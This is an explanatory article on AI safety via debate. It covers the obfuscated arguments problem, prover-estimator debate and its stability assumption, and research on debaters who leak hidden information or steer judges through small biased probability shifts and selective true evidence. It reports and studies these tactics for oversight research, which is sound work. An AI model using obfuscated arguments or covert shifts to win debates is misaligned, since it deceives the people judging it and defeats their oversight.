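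In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe one trick that still worked, which they call the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater presents a long argument that contains a fatal error, and neither debater knows where the error is.

### An error that nobody can locate

To build such an argument, the dishonest debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if their answer were right, but has about a 50% chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They argue that the subclaim is true and that it supports their answer, then defend each of these two claims in the same way, and so on.

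Suppose *F* is false and *A* is a statement that is equally likely to be true or false as far as either debater can tell. The dishonest debater claims that "*A* is true" and that "if *A* is true, then *F* is true". The first claim is false if *A* is false, and the second is false if *A* is true, so exactly one is false, but nobody knows which. Splitting both claims in the same way gives four claims, again with exactly one false. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, and each is more than 99% likely to be true.

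Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater who says that it is prime can choose some number *X* and claim that RSA-2048 has no factors below *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't tell which without information about the factors that nobody has.

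Similarly, a physics expert may see at once that an answer violates the conservation of energy, while the opponent defends it with forty separate claims about the forces on an object. The violation shows that the answer is false, but not which of the claims is wrong.

The honest debater can still say that one of the steps must be wrong, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater considers safe to trust and the other says probably contains a mistake. Any step the judge examines will be correct if the argument is honest, and almost certainly correct if it isn't. Judges will therefore reject long correct arguments if they accept the objection, and believe obfuscated ones if they ignore it.

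Judges can't simply distrust long arguments either, because honest ones are often long. Barnes and Christiano show two honest arguments about physics that each had around 30 claims when less than half of the argument had been written out. At the bottom of these trees of claims, the debaters' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points, roughly 100% against 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which is hard for someone who doesn't know physics.

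A reader suggested starting a second debate about whether the argument is suspicious. That could work for RSA-2048, where the honest debater can explain that finding factors is much harder than checking the proof behind the quick test, so Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice. But an expert's suspicion may rest only on a sense, gained from solving many problems, that one approach will get messy. A judge without that experience has little reason to trust it.

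The evidence that obfuscation works is limited. The team could construct such arguments for all the physics questions it was studying, but it did not systematically test whether other experts could find the errors. Beth Barnes, one of the researchers, told Filan (2021) that the team had not firmly established the problem by experiment, though she was pessimistic about it. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things developers would need before relying on debate.

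### Why spot checks fail

If an argument has 100 steps and one of them is false, checking five steps at random finds the false one 5% of the time. Someone who first thought the argument equally likely to be sound or to contain one false step should be only 51% confident that it is sound after all five steps pass. To have a 95% chance of finding the false step, they would need to check 95 steps.

As with the randomised tests of a multiplication, spot checks work much better when a few errors can't overturn the result. If the conclusion can be false only when at least 20 of the 100 steps are false, then whenever it is false, five checks will find a false step at least 68% of the time, and 13 checks at least 95% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can support only arguments that are robust in this way or short enough to search. They believe many important decisions can't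 be justified by either kind.

Another option is to require the whole argument in writing, so that an opponent can point to any unsupported statement. This works if the debaters can write out every step in terms the judge understands. For a large program, they would have to explain how and why each piece of code works, and debate was appealing partly because nobody would have to do this.

### The same problem without an opponent

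In amplification, copies of a model answer the subquestions, and nobody argues the other side. Barnes says the equivalent of an obfuscated argument here is a set of subquestions that includes some the model can't answer.

Suppose someone asks a model whether RSA-2048 is prime. The model divides the range that contains the smaller factor into 1,000 intervals and asks a different copy of itself whether each interval contains a factor. Every copy answers "almost certainly not", and 999 of them are right. If the model treats each answer as "no" when it combines them, it wrongly concludes that the number is prime.

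Using the quick test instead would give the right answer. But someone who sees only a few of the subquestions and answers can't always tell a good split from a bad one, because nearly all the answers look fine in both. Checking everything would solve this, but it would require all the work that splitting was supposed to save.

### Estimating instead of finding the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed *prover-estimator debate* in 2025 so that an honest opponent would no longer have to find the error. A corrected version with three more authors followed in July 2026, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. The prover, Alice, makes the argument, and the estimator, Bob, only says how likely its parts are to be true. In the corrected version, the debate goes as follows:

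1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob estimates the probability that the right answer is yes. Alice gets a small initial reward if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's estimate.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob estimates how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is.
4. A computer randomly draws one combination using Bob's probabilities and works out whether it makes the main claim true. Alice gains or loses depending on how this result compares with Bob's earlier estimate.
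5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with it.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and the result replaces the computer's draw.

Alice's payoff in each round is

weight × *s* × (*m* − *p*)

where *p* is Bob's earlier probability for the claim, and *m* is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. The value of *s* is 1 if Alice said that Bob's estimate was too low, −1 if she said it was too high and 0 if she said it was about right. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Later rounds have larger weights.

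In a slightly simplified version of the paper's factoring example, Alice falsely claims that a number like RSA-2048 is prime. She divides the range containing the smaller factor into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. In an ordinary debate, Bob would have to choose the interval with the factor, and he would fail nine times out of ten. Here he can reply that exactly one interval contains it, with a 10% chance for each. This agrees with his earlier answer that the number isn't prime, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison.

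She now has to pick one interval and say whether Bob's 10% is too high or too low, but she doesn't know where the factor is either. If she splits that interval into ten, Bob gives each part a 1% chance, or 0.1% after a third split.

Suppose that a judge could then look up whether the last interval contains a factor. If Alice says that Bob overestimated the chance, she gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the remaining case. Her average gain is zero, so obfuscation doesn't help her unless she can locate the hidden error herself.

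If Alice tells the truth and Bob wrongly doubts her, she can choose the subclaim he doubts most. Either he keeps doubting true subclaims until the judge confirms one, or he becomes honest partway through and contradicts his earlier estimate. He loses either way, and the larger weights in later rounds make up for anything Alice lost earlier.

### When small doubts add up

A dishonest Bob can keep his losses small by spreading his error across the steps of an argument. Suppose that Alice's argument is correct and needs all ten of its steps. Bob says that the conclusion has a 50% chance of being true, that at most one step is false, and that each step has a 5% chance of being the false one. These estimates are consistent with each other, but he is wrong by 50 percentage points about the conclusion and by only 5 about any step. If Alice splits a step into ten necessary parts, he can be wrong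 by 0.5 points about each part, and after another split by 0.05, so he loses almost nothing when the judge finally confirms a claim.

The honest Bob answered the obfuscated argument about factors the same way, spreading his doubt over many parts because he couldn't find the error. The judge can't tell the two situations apart, so Alice can't count on winning with a correct argument that depends on every step.

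Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that correct arguments are *stable*. A split is *ρ*-stable if errors of at most *ε* in the probability of each subclaim change the probability of the conclusion by at most *ρ* × *ε*. With ten necessary steps, *ρ* is 10, because errors of 5 percentage points in each step can add up to an error of 50 points in the conclusion.

Their example of a more stable argument is the claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. The claim fails if a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong. Overturning a random quarter of them gives each favourable study a 25% chance of being wrong, but makes the claim false every time. The error in the conclusion (100%) is four times the error in each study (25%), so *ρ* is 4.

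The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as *ρ* to the power of the number of rounds. The last column gives *ρ*⁵, the value for five rounds, only as a guide to scale.

| Type of argument | *ρ* | *ρ*⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Three true pieces of evidence, any two of which are enough | 1.5 | 8 |
| A majority of studies, when two thirds are favourable | 4 | 1,024 |
| Ten steps, all of them necessary | 10 | 100,000 |

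When an argument has ten necessary steps, the new method is no better than an ordinary debate in which Bob picks steps at random. Using more evidence in each round can make an argument more stable, but it also makes Bob's work harder. The paper's upper limit on the computation he needs rises at least eightfold with each subclaim added to a round, so an argument can't present a hundred studies at once.

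### What the theorem promises

If Alice can split a question stably and knows the right answer to every subclaim, she can guarantee herself a certain level of reward by telling the truth, whatever Bob does. If she lies, Bob can use her own abilities and a limited amount of extra computation to bring her average reward down towards what her correct answers alone would earn. When these conditions hold for nearly every question and training reaches the right equilibrium, Alice answers almost all questions correctly. In that equilibrium, Alice settles on a strategy and Bob finds his best reply to it, so developers should update Bob several times for each update to Alice.

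Stability is needed only to get correct arguments accepted. Without it, Bob can still prevent Alice from benefiting from false ones. A developer who misjudges stability would therefore lose useful answers but wouldn't start rewarding dishonest arguments. The 2025 version defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in the main theorem. The three authors who joined later found and corrected the error.

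The guarantee is about average rewards over many questions, so the judge may still get a particular debate wrong. The proof also shows only that a suitable strategy for Bob exists. It constructs one using the true answers, which nobody has in practice, so training would have to find such a strategy another way.

Bob also has to know roughly what Alice knows. When a reader asked what happens if only Alice knows where the flaw is, co-author Geoffrey Irving answered that the method assumes two similar models. He expects a much stronger Alice to find arguments that Bob can't defend against.

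### Do real judgments meet the conditions?

The method is probably best suited to scientific questions with many separate studies. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), an earlier summary of the method, reports a proof that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. It leaves open how often such evidence exists and whether a human judge can tell that it is independent. For example, a judge may mistake ten papers that all rest on one theory for ten independent pieces of evidence.

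Choosing a research direction is a worse fit for the theorem, which assumes that the question has a correct yes-or-no answer and that human judgment settles the claims at the bottom. If reasonable experts disagree about whether a method is promising, no judge can supply that answer. The judge may also share a bias with the whole field. When a reader asked what would happen if judges consistently found pleasant claims more probable, Irving replied that such systematic bias can make even the full argument unsafe, before anyone shortens it into a debate. He considers this a big issue, partly because many organisations plan to use such methods to automate safety research, and people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

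Strategic judgments can depend heavily on a single fact. For example, troops near the border are preparing an attack if an intercepted order is genuine, but may be on their autumn exercise if it is forged. Other reports can help establish whether the order is genuine, but if they don't bear on this or share a source, there is no stable argument.

Design decisions often have several necessary conditions. The city must be able to afford the tram, and the tram must reach the right districts. The planner can make the case for each condition more robust, for example by obtaining three independent cost estimates and requiring two to agree. But the tram still has to meet every condition, so the remaining doubts add up. Mathematical claims have the same difficulty. For these, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring proofs that a computer can check, and using debate for the less exact claims.

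### What experiments with people should show

Barnes discussed the 2025 version with its authors and Jacob Pfau, another researcher. The mathematics impressed her, but she didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscation is a problem. In her view, the original problem was telling certain honest arguments apart from obfuscated ones, and the new method doesn't solve the examples where she had found that problem. It had always been possible to reject every argument that might be obfuscated.

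Pfau asked why the result didn't count for more, since one might have feared that false arguments would win and the new method prevents this. They seem to have disagreed mainly about what the problem was. The theorem should reassure someone worried about rewarding false arguments, at least where its assumptions hold. But learning everything a model knows still requires a way to accept long, delicate arguments that are correct.

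Barnes saw two reasons for hope. The first is that obfuscation may be rare in practice, perhaps because debaters can usually find a compact, stable argument for anything they know. The honest players in her experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. The second is that somebody might design a debate that detects whether the debaters would know where a flaw was if there were one. A check of this kind would explain why people can trust a long proof from someone who understands its structure.

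Barnes wanted experiments to test whether well-informed, trained judges who engage deeply with each case reach the right answer very reliably. Many studies test only whether debate beats some other method by a statistically significant margin. That takes many cases, so each has to be cheap and shallow. Debate could pass such a test by raising judges' accuracy from 60% to 65%, even if a skilled dishonest debater still won often.

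Irving agreed, and said that experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscation. He wanted more experiments with people and new sets of questions designed to reveal the problem. Pfau suggested asking whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, and letting only the debaters see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could then present a different but valid proof, so the judge would have to consider which proof a textbook would naturally use, a judgment similar to the taste that research decisions require.

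We have learned little about obfuscation so far from an attempt to train AI models with the new method. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small models (one to eight billion parameters) to debate questions about long texts. The prover barely changed during training, and the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the original claim, and the estimator gave most of them a probability near 50%. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the method's incentives and what models can learn through ordinary training. But models that can't split a question sensibly are a poor test of that explanation, and the experiment included no arguments with deliberately hidden errors.

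### True evidence that suggests something else

The choice of evidence can affect what else people conclude from an argument, even when the verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. If it is, a debater can choose among many pieces of true evidence to prove it, and may pick those that suggest neglected maintenance as the cause. The judge then reaches the right verdict on safety but may also blame the maintenance company, even though nobody in the debate had to prove that the company was at fault.

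Holland and colleagues analyse this in a mathematical model where a debater reports a probability at each step and an opponent can challenge inaccurate reports. The debater shifts every report slightly in a direction that depends on some hidden fact. If each shift is small enough, the opponent has no grounds for a challenge and the debater's chance of winning hardly changes. In the simplest case, this holds for shifts below about 0.04 percentage points. One such shift reveals almost nothing, but over enough steps the shifts can reveal a substantial part of the hidden fact.

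As a remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent also challenge the average error over many recent steps, because random errors largely cancel out and deliberate shifts don't. A debater whose shifts are large enough for this check to catch almost always loses, while an honest debater still wins at least three fifths of the time when the claim is true. The judge has to do more work, and smaller shifts still pass. The result covers only how much information the debate record contains. They did not test whether people notice this information or draw false conclusions from it.

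Selecting evidence about the bridge is harder to detect than shifting numbers, because each item is accurate and relevant. The way the evidence is presented can also mislead. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) uses courtroom debates in which the evidence is fixed and speakers present it in biased ways. For instance, when the defence questions a single timestamp, a speaker accuses it of rejecting all digital records. In another kind of bias, a speaker leaves out all but two plausible explanations, then treats evidence against one as proof of the other.

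The later rules for the physics debates offer a partial defence, because they let debaters argue about whether a set of true claims supported the answer. That protects the verdict on the bridge's safety but not people's beliefs about its maintenance, which the debate doesn't cover. Before the judge's report goes to the council, someone could read it and list every conclusion it seems to suggest. If neglected maintenance is on the list and the council might act on it, the maintenance needs its own inquiry, with evidence that a different person selects.
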